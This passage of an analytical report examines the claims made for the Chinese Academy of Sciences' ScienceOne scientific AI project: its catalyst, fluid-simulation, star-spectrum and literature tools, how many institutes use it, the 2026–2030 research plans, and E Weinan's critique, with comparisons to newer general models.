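The catalyst agent is probably S1-MatAgent, or a successor to it, because CAS claimed a 30-minute search for that tool in November 2025. The agent narrowed 20 million recipes to 13, so it judged about 11,000 a second. That speed is possible for a trained model that estimates performance, but not for detailed quantum-chemical calculations on each recipe. The 30 minutes also can't include making and testing the materials, because Sun and colleagues' durability test alone took 600 times as long.

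iFeng Tech's report does not name the new catalyst, the reaction or the material it beat by 38%. It also doesn't define activity, and the definition makes a large difference. To split water, for instance, a device needs more than the theoretical minimum voltage, and chemists call the excess the overpotential, η. Over a limited range, the current i grows with it as

i = i₀ × 10^(η/b)

where i₀ and b depend on the catalyst. If b is 60 millivolts (mV), a typical value, a catalyst gives 38% more current when it needs only about 8 mV less. A catalyst that lowered an overpotential of 356 mV by 38% would need 135 mV less, a far greater improvement.

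The ceramics institute has described a different catalyst project in enough detail to judge. The Shanghai Institute of Ceramics' *Machine Learning Reveals Key Sites in High-Entropy Catalysts* explains how its researchers, with colleagues at Beihang University, looked for a better catalyst for the reaction that releases oxygen from water:

- They calculated the properties of 4,822 structures and trained a model on the results. Its average error on the overpotential was 4.5 mV.
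- The model screened 17,500 candidates for activity and stability, and the researchers selected eight.
- DREAMLab, the institute's automated laboratory, made and tested all eight.
- The best one, a cobalt compound with titanium, iron, nickel and zinc, had an overpotential of 263 mV, compared with 356 mV for the same compound without the added metals.

That is a 26% reduction, which does not match the July figure, although researchers could express the same improvement in other ways. The baseline is also weak, because a cobalt compound without additives isn't necessarily the best catalyst available.

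ScienceOne does not appear in the institute's account. The prediction model builds on EquiformerV2, a neural network for atomic structures, and the institute had its own automated laboratory. ScienceOne may have added the software that reads the literature, accepts requests in ordinary language and runs the other programs. Without a paper on the July catalyst, nobody outside the project can tell whether that software improved the catalyst.

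### Fluid simulation in ten seconds

Conventional software for simulating air or water flow divides the space around an object into a mesh of small cells, then solves the equations of motion repeatedly until the flow in all the cells is consistent. This can take a lot of computing time. In *Faster by Design*, Malossi (2026) puts one detailed simulation of a race car at tens of thousands of core-hours (hours of work by a single processor core).

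Zhao describes the software made with the Institute of Mechanics as "mesh-free". *SMART* (2026), a paper on another group's model, explains the general idea. A neural network is trained on the shapes of many objects and the flow that conventional software calculated for them. An engineer then supplies a new shape and a list of points, and the network estimates the pressure or speed at each point without a mesh. Conventional simulations are still needed, but only once, to produce the training data.

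A ten-second answer is 1,800 times as fast as a conventional calculation, which takes five hours according to the academy's August 2025 slides. An engineer could evaluate more than 8,000 shapes in a day instead of about five.

The claimed error of 5% is harder to interpret. ScienceOne's earlier flow model, UniField, had a relative error of 19.20% on a public dataset of cars. The new software may be more accurate, cover fewer kinds of object or use a different measure. The measure matters because errors in pressure can cancel out when an engineer adds up the total force. If the true force on each of four panels is 100 and a model predicts 120, 80, 110 and 95, the average error per panel is about 14%, but the total is 405 instead of 400, an error of just over 1%.

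An error of 5% can also be too large for choosing between similar designs. If one car has a drag of 100 and another 98, the model could easily put them in the wrong order. Malossi's own model, trained on simulations that experts at the Italian company Dallara had checked, is accurate enough for early-stage design, according to that paper. The CAS software might also be useful at that stage, with conventional simulation or a wind tunnel used for the final choice.

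ScienceOne probably contributed more here than in the chemistry projects, because its own team had developed UniField. But *S1-Omni* describes no decoder for flows, so the software presumably relies on a separate specialist model. The result is evidence for the wider project but provides little evidence about Omni.

### How the star-spectrum agent inspects a candidate

LAMOST, a CAS telescope in Hebei province, can record the spectra of about 4,000 objects at once. *MSFA-Net* (2026) reports that the telescope's latest data release contains about 28 million spectra. Software can search an archive this large for rare objects, but astronomers still check the candidates by eye. For one catalogue of cataclysmic variables (pairs of stars in which a white dwarf pulls gas from its companion), experts inspected about 170,000 candidates and confirmed 323.

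Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-o3*, built an agent for this last check. It is probably the one presented in July, since the team included Li Linjing of ScienceOne and astronomers from the National Astronomical Observatories, and a CAS strategic research programme funded the work. The agent examines a possible cataclysmic variable as follows:

1. A program draws the whole spectrum as a graph. The instructions describe the features to look for and the objects that astronomers often confuse with the target.
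2. The agent requests a close-up of one range of wavelengths, such as 6,400 to 6,700 ångströms (Å), which includes a hydrogen line at 6,563 Å.
3. It checks whether the line is unusually broad. Gas orbiting the white dwarf moves towards and away from the Earth, which shifts its light by Δλ = λv/c, where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. A spread of 1,000 kilometres per second widens this line by about 22 Å.
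4. If the evidence is unclear, the agent requests other ranges, such as the one around a helium line at 4,686 Å. It can do this up to eight times before it answers yes or no.

GPT-5 drafted example inspections for training the agent, and astronomers corrected them. The team used roughly 1,000 examples, each approved by three experts. It then trained the agent with reinforcement learning on spectra that had only a yes-or-no label. Both stages improved the agent's performance, and so did the close-ups. Without access to the close-ups, the 7-billion-parameter version's F1 score fell from 76.5 to 55.8.

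### Where the "about 50%" could come from

The main test covers five kinds of rare star. For each kind, the team chose false candidates that closely resemble the real ones.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Average F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Spec-o3, 7 billion parameters | 88.7 | 76.5 |
| GaiaNet, the best specialist by average F1 | 89.0 | 64.9 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 85.5 | 52.3 |
| S1-VL after training on the example inspections | 68.4 | 42.2 |
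| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Spec-o3's starting model | 30.6 | 28.3 |
| S1-VL | 34.9 | 27.9 |

Zhao wrote that the agent's accuracy was about 50% better than that of the best existing method. Spec-o3's F1 score is 46% higher than o3's and 48.2 points higher than its starting model's, so the figure could come from either comparison. Its F1 score is only 18% higher than GaiaNet's. Spec-o3 was slightly less accurate than GaiaNet, but accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that always answered no would be right about 83% of the time.

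The specialist models also did better on one of the five kinds, carbon stars. CarbonNet, a model for finding them, scored 87.5, compared with 80.2 for Spec-o3. Jia and colleagues point out that astronomers use models like CarbonNet for the first search, not the final check.

The published scores reveal what kind of mistakes the agent makes. With n test spectra, the number of errors is E = (1 − accuracy) × n, and the number of real objects the model found is

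found = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1))

with both scores written as fractions. On cataclysmic variables, Spec-o3 found about 214 of 229 and wrongly accepted about 86 of the 1,229 other objects. CarbonNet, the best specialist on this kind, found about 174 and wrongly accepted about 52. On white dwarfs Spec-o3 was much less reliable, and roughly three in five of the objects it accepted were something else.

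Real searches contain a much smaller share of true objects than the test did. If the test's error rates had applied to the 170,000 candidates for the earlier catalogue, the agent would have accepted about 300 of the 323 real objects and almost 12,000 false ones. Astronomers would still have had to check its selection, but at ten seconds a spectrum that would have taken about 34 hours instead of more than 470. The agent would have needed about nine and a half hours on a server with eight Nvidia H100 processors.

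Spec-o3's best result may be on data from other telescopes. Without further training, it had average F1 scores of 81.1 on spectra from the American survey SDSS and 77.4 on spectra from DESI, another American survey. None of the three specialist models exceeded 57.3 on either survey, although all had scored around 70 on the same kinds of star in LAMOST data.

Six astronomers also rated a sample of the agent's explanations, mostly favourably. But the agent has no way to pass uncertain cases to an expert, and it does not use other evidence that astronomers rely on, such as changes in brightness. The paper does not cover the other claim made at the launch, that the star agent had cut "parameter simulation" from hours to minutes.

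The published agent is built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The ScienceOne model S1-VL appears only as a comparison, though it is more than four times as large and its training included astronomical data. After training on the same example inspections, S1-VL scored 42.2 and the smaller Qwen model 41.6, so ScienceOne's scientific training gave almost no advantage on this task. CAS may have moved the agent to a ScienceOne model before installing it at the observatories, but the test results do not apply to that version.

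### The literature compass and its citations

The ScienceOne project contributed more to the literature compass than to the chemistry and astronomy tools, because it built the compass from the start. The compass grew out of S1-Literature, a 2025 review-writing program. Zhao reports that it has produced nearly 40,000 reviews and answered more than a million questions.

The number of reviews is weak evidence of how long they were or how much they were used. The 2025 slides described both short reviews of about a thousand characters and long ones of ten thousand or more, and a researcher could generate several versions and discard them all. The three hours are also hard to compare with the 20 minutes CAS claimed for literature work a year earlier, because neither claim specifies the task.

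The 90% figure for "evidence attribution" needs a definition too. *SurGE* (2025), a benchmark for automatically written reviews, judges a citation at three levels:

- Is the cited paper relevant to the topic of the review?
- Does it belong in the section that cites it?
- Does it support the sentence it is attached to?

A cited paper can fit a review's topic much more easily than it can fit the sentence that cites it. A paper on aspirin and heart disease suits a review of aspirin, even if the sentence that cites it is about headaches. *SurGE* compares the text only with each paper's title and abstract, so this kind of test can miss evidence in the body of the paper.

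If the 90% refers to individual sentences, a review with 200 citations would have about 20 unsupported ones on average. Most reviews would have between 12 and 28, since the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4. Only about a third of passages with ten citations would be free of errors, since 0.9¹⁰ is 0.35. Because the reader does not know which citations are wrong, finding them would mean checking all 200. At three minutes each, that would take ten hours, more than three times as long as the program needs to write the review.

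A program may invent a paper, which a reader can discover by searching for it. It may also cite a real paper for more than it shows, for example by turning a result in mice into a statement about people. *DeepSurvey* (2026) summarises an earlier program, AutoSurvey, and reports that such overgeneralisation made up 51% of its citation errors. Readers are less likely to notice this kind of error, because the cited paper exists and is on the right subject.

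A published comparison suggests that AI models can cite accurately. Nature Asia, in a summary of a *Nature* paper, reports that OpenScholar, an open model that searches 45 million papers, cited as accurately as human experts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o invented citations 78 to 90% of the time. The literature compass has no known result on the same test, so its 90% cannot be compared with either model's result. The problem extends beyond ScienceOne. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that no widely adopted program of this type certifies its references as free of invented or misattributed sources.

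### How many institutes use ScienceOne

Zhao counts more than 50 CAS institutes as users, perhaps half of the academy's total. Liu and Fan report only Zhao's other figure, more than 30 outside bodies, while iFeng Tech refers to dozens of organisations and over a hundred applications.

None of these reports defines "use". Zhao's word, 落地, literally means "to land" and can refer to anything from a trial account to a system that a laboratory relies on every day. In one example from the article, Wang Ting, an engineer on the ScienceOne team, recalled that scientists on an expedition to the Tibetan Plateau had asked the model a single question about their field and found its answer more precise than those of general models. An institute where one person had asked such a question could count as a user, and so could the observatories, where CAS says it has installed the star agent.

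The figures also show no growth. Xinhua had already reported more than 50 CAS institutes in April 2026, and Zhao repeated both numbers in an article on 7 September. Both are minimums, so the true totals may have risen, but the reports include no count of active users to show it.

Accounts differ on the platform's size. Zhao counts more than 8,000 research tools and skills, while iFeng Tech reports over 2,000 tools and over 3,000 reusable skills. The September article reports that Beijing's science authorities chose ScienceOne as one of 16 model cases of AI in research. It gives no selection criteria and no new results from any laboratory.

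## July to December 2026: plans for the next years and newer general models

The national five-year plan calls for large scientific models without naming any, which leaves the choice of models to lower-level plans. Beijing published such a plan on 1 July 2026, and CAS released its own on 28 September. During the same months, a prominent member of CAS argued that the usual way of building scientific models, which ScienceOne follows, does not work. The general models that Omni outperformed in July had successors by November.

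### The academy's plan for 2026–2030

The CAS plan has a chapter on AI in research, and it names ScienceOne's foundation model. According to China Science Daily's *《中国科学院“十五五”发展规划》发布* (2026), the academy will strengthen four things, which it groups together as new scientific infrastructure:

- Panshi, the foundation model
- an "intelligent scientist" system (智能科学家系统)
- a scientific corpus, meaning a collection of texts and data for training models
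- scientific data centres

The article does not explain what the intelligent scientist is. It could be the virtual AI scientist that Zhang Jiajun described as the last stage of ScienceOne's development, or a robot laboratory like USTC's, which has a similar Chinese name (机器科学家). The corpus already exists in some form, since in July Zhao credited the corpus and several institutes with building Omni's 8 million training records.

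Describing ScienceOne as infrastructure could help CAS fund it. A research project ends after a few years, but a telescope or collider needs staff and money for as long as it runs, and CAS may now be able to argue that ScienceOne does too.

The chapter also describes a management platform that the academy will build under the name "Smart CAS" (智慧中国科学院). It will map each institute's capabilities, equipment and current tasks. Managers would use the map to move people and resources quickly to priority projects. CAS also wants its large facilities and field stations to collect data in common formats, which would make the data easier to use for training.

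Little of this is measurable. Lu Chengkuan's *中国科学院发布“十五五”规划* (2026) lists six goals for 2030, such as major progress in key technologies and a leading role in attracting talent, but none is specific to AI. Both articles give figures for the past five years, including nearly 20% of national science awards and a 21.1% rate of putting patented inventions to use. They give no budget, deadline or performance target for Panshi, so CAS could count almost any improved version as fulfilling this part of the plan. Xinhua's *Chinese Academy of Sciences sets priorities for sci-tech breakthroughs* (2026), a short English report, mentions AI-enabled research but not Panshi.

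### Beijing's plan for 2026–2028

A leading group of Beijing's Party committee issued the city's plan for AI in scientific research on 30 June, as Hua Ling reported in *北京重磅发布AI赋能科学研究实施方案* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). The Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026) divides the plan's 18 tasks among five areas: autonomous laboratories, applications, models, data, and support such as training and computing power.

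The laboratories are the centre of the plan. *北京力争到2028年建成全球科学智能创新中枢* (Bao He, 2026) describes them as combinations of AI, robots and fast instruments that can go from a hypothesis to a tested discovery without human help. They use calculations to choose experiments, then use the results to improve the next calculations. Beijing's plan goes further than the national plan, which does not require such laboratories.

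The applications cover high-energy physics, materials science, health care, life sciences, quantum technology and breeding. ScienceOne 100 has discipline models for at least three of these fields, so CAS institutes in Beijing are well placed if they apply for the city's projects.

The city wants to develop models at three levels: basic theory, general foundation models for science, and specialist models for narrower fields. Chen Hang (2026), in *北京拟到2028年建成辐射全球的科学智能创新中枢*, reports that the foundation and specialist models should be adapted to work together. This is close to the design of ScienceOne 100. Beijing Daily's *北京将打造全球科学智能创新中枢！* (2026) puts Panshi first among the city's achievements and reports that the plan supports upgrades to general scientific models. It also calls Panshi the first such model in China, but whether it was first depends on the definition, because a Shanghai institute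 had released the Baiyulan models in 2023.

In the same article, Xu Bo, whose institute leads ScienceOne and stands to benefit from the city's support, says the plan gives Chinese scientific models a clear path to development and large-scale use.

Bao names innovation vouchers and special bonds as two sources of money for the builders of autonomous laboratories. Innovation vouchers are a subsidy that typically helps smaller companies pay for research services. Special bonds are a form of local government borrowing, and a project normally has to earn enough to repay them. A laboratory that charges for experiments could repay them more easily than a free model like Omni. None of the reports mentions a sum, or any money set aside for foundation models.

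| | CAS plan | Beijing plan |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2026–2030 | 2026–2028 |
| Foundation models | Strengthen Panshi | Upgrade general scientific models and link them to specialist ones |
| Automated research | "Intelligent scientist" system | Autonomous laboratories, with standards to follow |
| Data | Corpus and data centres | City data centre and rules for managing data |
| Reported funding for AI | None specified | Vouchers and special bonds for laboratories, no sum |
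| Deadline | 2030, for six general goals | 2028, for "major original breakthroughs" and a global hub |
| Reported numerical target for AI | None | None |

An earlier Beijing plan was easier to check. The draft of *北京市加快人工智能赋能的科学研究高质量发展行动计划（2025-2027年）*, which the city's science commission released for comment, promised that shared AI facilities would serve at least 100 organisations by 2027. It also promised wide use of AI in at least four fields and at least eight model applications. In August 2026 the city named 16 model cases, including ScienceOne. If the city counts these towards its target of eight applications, it has already doubled that target, which suggests that the target was easy to meet.

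### A new platform in September

Two days after the CAS plan came out, the academy's computer network centre released Panshi Research Ecosystem 1.0 (磐石科研智能生态1.0). *磐石科研智能生态1.0发布* (Ni Sijie, 2026) describes a platform that combines data, models and tools and connects them to large national facilities and autonomous laboratories. A researcher could start with a hypothesis, search the literature, run simulations and experiments, and analyse the results in one place.

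The centre also started a partnership scheme, the "Torch Plan" (薪火计划), which nearly 100 institutes, universities and companies have joined. Members get access to computing power, sample datasets, software and a place to test their work. In the report, Ni does not say how the platform relates to the existing ScienceOne platform or mention a new version of the foundation model. Omni, from July, appears to be the latest version as of early December 2026.

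The new platform includes a system for evaluating AI models in five scientific fields and tracing where data and other resources came from, which could make ScienceOne easier to judge. However, the network centre also supplies computing power and data to ScienceOne, so its evaluation of Omni would not be independent. Other groups could check its results if the centre published the test questions, answers and scoring rules.

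### E Weinan's objection

The critic from CAS is E Weinan, the mathematician who coined the term "AI for science". He spoke at a congress in Beijing on 21 and 22 August. Chen Chunyou (2026) reported his remarks in the Science and Technology Daily article *AI for Science Shifts from Efficiency Boost to Systemic Reform of Research*. E argued that adding scientific abilities to a general model bit by bit cannot solve hard problems in basic science, and that a model for research needs a fundamentally new architecture. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) republished the article on one of its websites on 28 August.

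E had been blunter in a speech in Shanghai on 2 July, two weeks before Omni's launch. Ji Jingjie of the news outlet The Paper reported the speech in *科学智能时代，鄂维南呼吁科研体系实现“三个打破”* (2026). E said that developers of scientific foundation models try to add scientific ability to open general models, and that his side's attempts had shown this to be a "false proposition" (伪命题). The article gives no details of those attempts.

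In July, E argued that scientific reasoning, unusual kinds of data and complicated tools are among the hardest things for today's models to handle, and that later training and added parts cannot make up for a starting model that reasons poorly. He said that China's best general models still trailed the international frontier on some tests of mathematical reasoning, which he considered the biggest risk to China's strategy. He also warned that China imports many of the precise instruments that produce good experimental data.

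In August E put more weight on the design of the models. In an interview with Shen Chunlei, published as *鄂维南院士：AI时代，科研体系该怎么建？* (2026), he gave three reasons why large language models fall short:

- The training text lacks much of the reasoning that science needs, such as every step of a mathematician's proof.
- Predicting the next token suits language, but images and space are a different kind of problem.
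- Experiments require contact with the physical world, which these models were not designed for.

The July and August arguments lead to different remedies. If the starting model is too weak, the ScienceOne team could build on a stronger general model, but a stronger model of the same kind would not be enough if next-token prediction is the obstacle.

Wang Jian, the director of Zhejiang Lab, made a related criticism at the August congress, as Zhao reported in *王坚：科学基础模型不是大语言模型的一个“垂直应用”* (2026). Wang argued that an AI that reads papers learns only from text about the data, not the data itself. He said that in the earth sciences, more than 70% of the key information is in the original signals, such as seismic waves. He wants models that represent text, code and scientific data in a single shared space, with the data as "first-class citizens".

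Both men have their own projects to promote. E chairs the academic committee of the AI for Science Institute in Beijing, which built a research platform with the company DP Technology (深势科技). Beijing Daily reports that the platform has more than 4.5 million users. Wang's laboratory has built its own scientific foundation model, 021, which has on the order of a hundred billion parameters. Neither man is reported to have mentioned ScienceOne by name.

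### Does Omni escape the objection?

At the time of the launch, iFeng Tech reported Xu Nan as saying that Omni was a new attempt to work out how such models should be built, rather than a simple upgrade.

E's July argument nevertheless applies to Omni almost unchanged. The ScienceOne team built Omni's core by further training an open Alibaba model, and attached decoders to it. If that core cannot reason through a hard problem, the decoders cannot either, because they only turn hidden states and the original input into a result. The team also acknowledges that it did no large-scale scientific pretraining.

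Omni better addresses the August argument about next-token prediction because separate decoders produce its numbers, protein sites and molecular structures. These decoders solve a problem with the form of the output, but not with the reasoning that comes before it.

Wang's criticism is harder to answer, because the part of Omni that writes the reasoning receives a spectrum only as a picture, without the measured values. *S1-Omni* defends keeping different kinds of data separate, arguing that a shared set of tokens is not enough to unify scientific knowledge.

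Omni cannot carry out an experiment by itself, but the robot chemist at USTC can, and ScienceOne directs its agents. The wider project therefore answers the part of the objection about contact with the physical world better than the model does.

The team could test E's July argument by training the same decoders on the same records with a weaker and a stronger starting model. If the scores rose sharply with the starting model's ability to reason, E would be right that the foundation matters most. If they hardly changed, Omni's present tasks would depend more on the data and the decoders. The result would apply only to tasks like those in the paper, not to the hard basic problems E was talking about.

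### What general models did in 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, 2026).

A square grid shows why the question is difficult. If 10,000 points form a 100 by 100 grid with neighbouring points one unit apart, 19,800 pairs are one unit apart. If the grid is shrunk so that points five steps apart are one unit apart, the number rises to 56,248, because 3² + 4² = 5² and so a point three steps across and four up is as far away as one five steps straight ahead. Larger grids allow distances that occur in even more directions.

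Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this. In the usual form, for any ε > 0, however small, n points have fewer than

n^(1 + ε)

pairs at unit distance once n is large enough. Disproving this takes one fixed ε and a way to arrange more and more points so that they keep breaking the limit. No computer search through examples can settle it, because the argument has to work for sets of points of unlimited size.

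This is evidence against the stronger version of E's objection. He said in August that existing models could hardly solve truly difficult scientific problems, giving mathematical proof as his example, but a general model had settled a famous mathematical problem three months earlier. The result fits his July argument better, since it shows how much a very capable general model can do. It does not test his point about the physical world, because proving a theorem doesn't require laboratory work.

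In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 showed signs of binding to all five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarises a *Nature* news report.

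There are about 10⁷⁸ possible proteins that are 60 amino acids long, so a success rate of 11% is far better than blind guessing. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that made 20 would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. Binding is only an early step towards a drug, because a drug must also be safe, stable and effective in the body.

GPT-6.2 did not achieve the 11% alone, because specialist models helped supply the amino-acid sequences and choose the candidates. Running the specialist programs without GPT-6.2 would show how much it contributed, as the ScienceOne team's test of SimpleFold alone did for Omni. OpenAI's experiment is still a good example of combining a general model with specialist tools, and the ScienceOne team presents Omni as an alternative to this approach.

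### Open problems and bounded predictions

Omni's tests measure something different. When Omni estimates how well a molecule dissolves, the answer must be a single number on a known scale. The team has trained it on many solved examples of the same question, and a program can measure its error against the correct value, which is already in a dataset.

Nobody knew the answer to Erdős's problem, or even whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. Protein design lies in between, because its goal is clear but it has a vast number of possible answers, and only an experiment can show whether a new one works.

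Success at either kind of task is therefore weak evidence of ability at the other. For example, a model that disproves a famous conjecture may still give solubility in the wrong units. Nearly all of Omni's published tests are at the level of a single-task assistant on Guo and colleagues' scale for AI systems.

Laboratories often need bounded predictions. The USTC system screened roughly ten million candidate materials by computer. A general model that reasoned for an hour about each one would need more than a thousand years on a single machine, while a small decoder could screen them quickly.

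The two kinds of evidence also have different weaknesses. *S1-Omni* reports losses as well as wins, so readers can calculate a success rate. A company that announces that its model solved an open problem doesn't have to disclose how many others the model failed to solve. The OpenAI model that produced the May result was also internal, while any laboratory with enough computing power can download and run Omni.

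### Newer opponents for Omni

The ScienceOne team compared Omni with GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2, which the model-testing company Artificial Analysis assessed in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026). Google had moved on to Gemini 4, whose safety testing it described in October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Omni's win rates of 95.5% and 83.3% are therefore against an earlier generation of models.

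No one is known to have published a rerun of Omni's tests against the newer models or an independent evaluation of Omni on the same tasks. Beijing's choice of ScienceOne as a model case was an award rather than an evaluation. The closest evidence comes from Ostarkov and colleagues, who tested GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2, on some of the same properties but did not test Omni.

Omni's lead is probably most at risk on properties of molecules and materials, which make up almost three-quarters of its tests. Gemini-3.1-Pro had already won eight of these tests. If Gemini 4 won ten more, Omni's win rate against Google's models would fall from 83% to 68%. Unless general models can use similar tools, Omni's lead on protein sites and spectra may last longer, because its decoders were built for those outputs.

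Because Omni's weights are public, an outside group can run the comparison without the team's help. To repeat the original tests exactly, the group would also need the list of test molecules and the prompts given to the general models.
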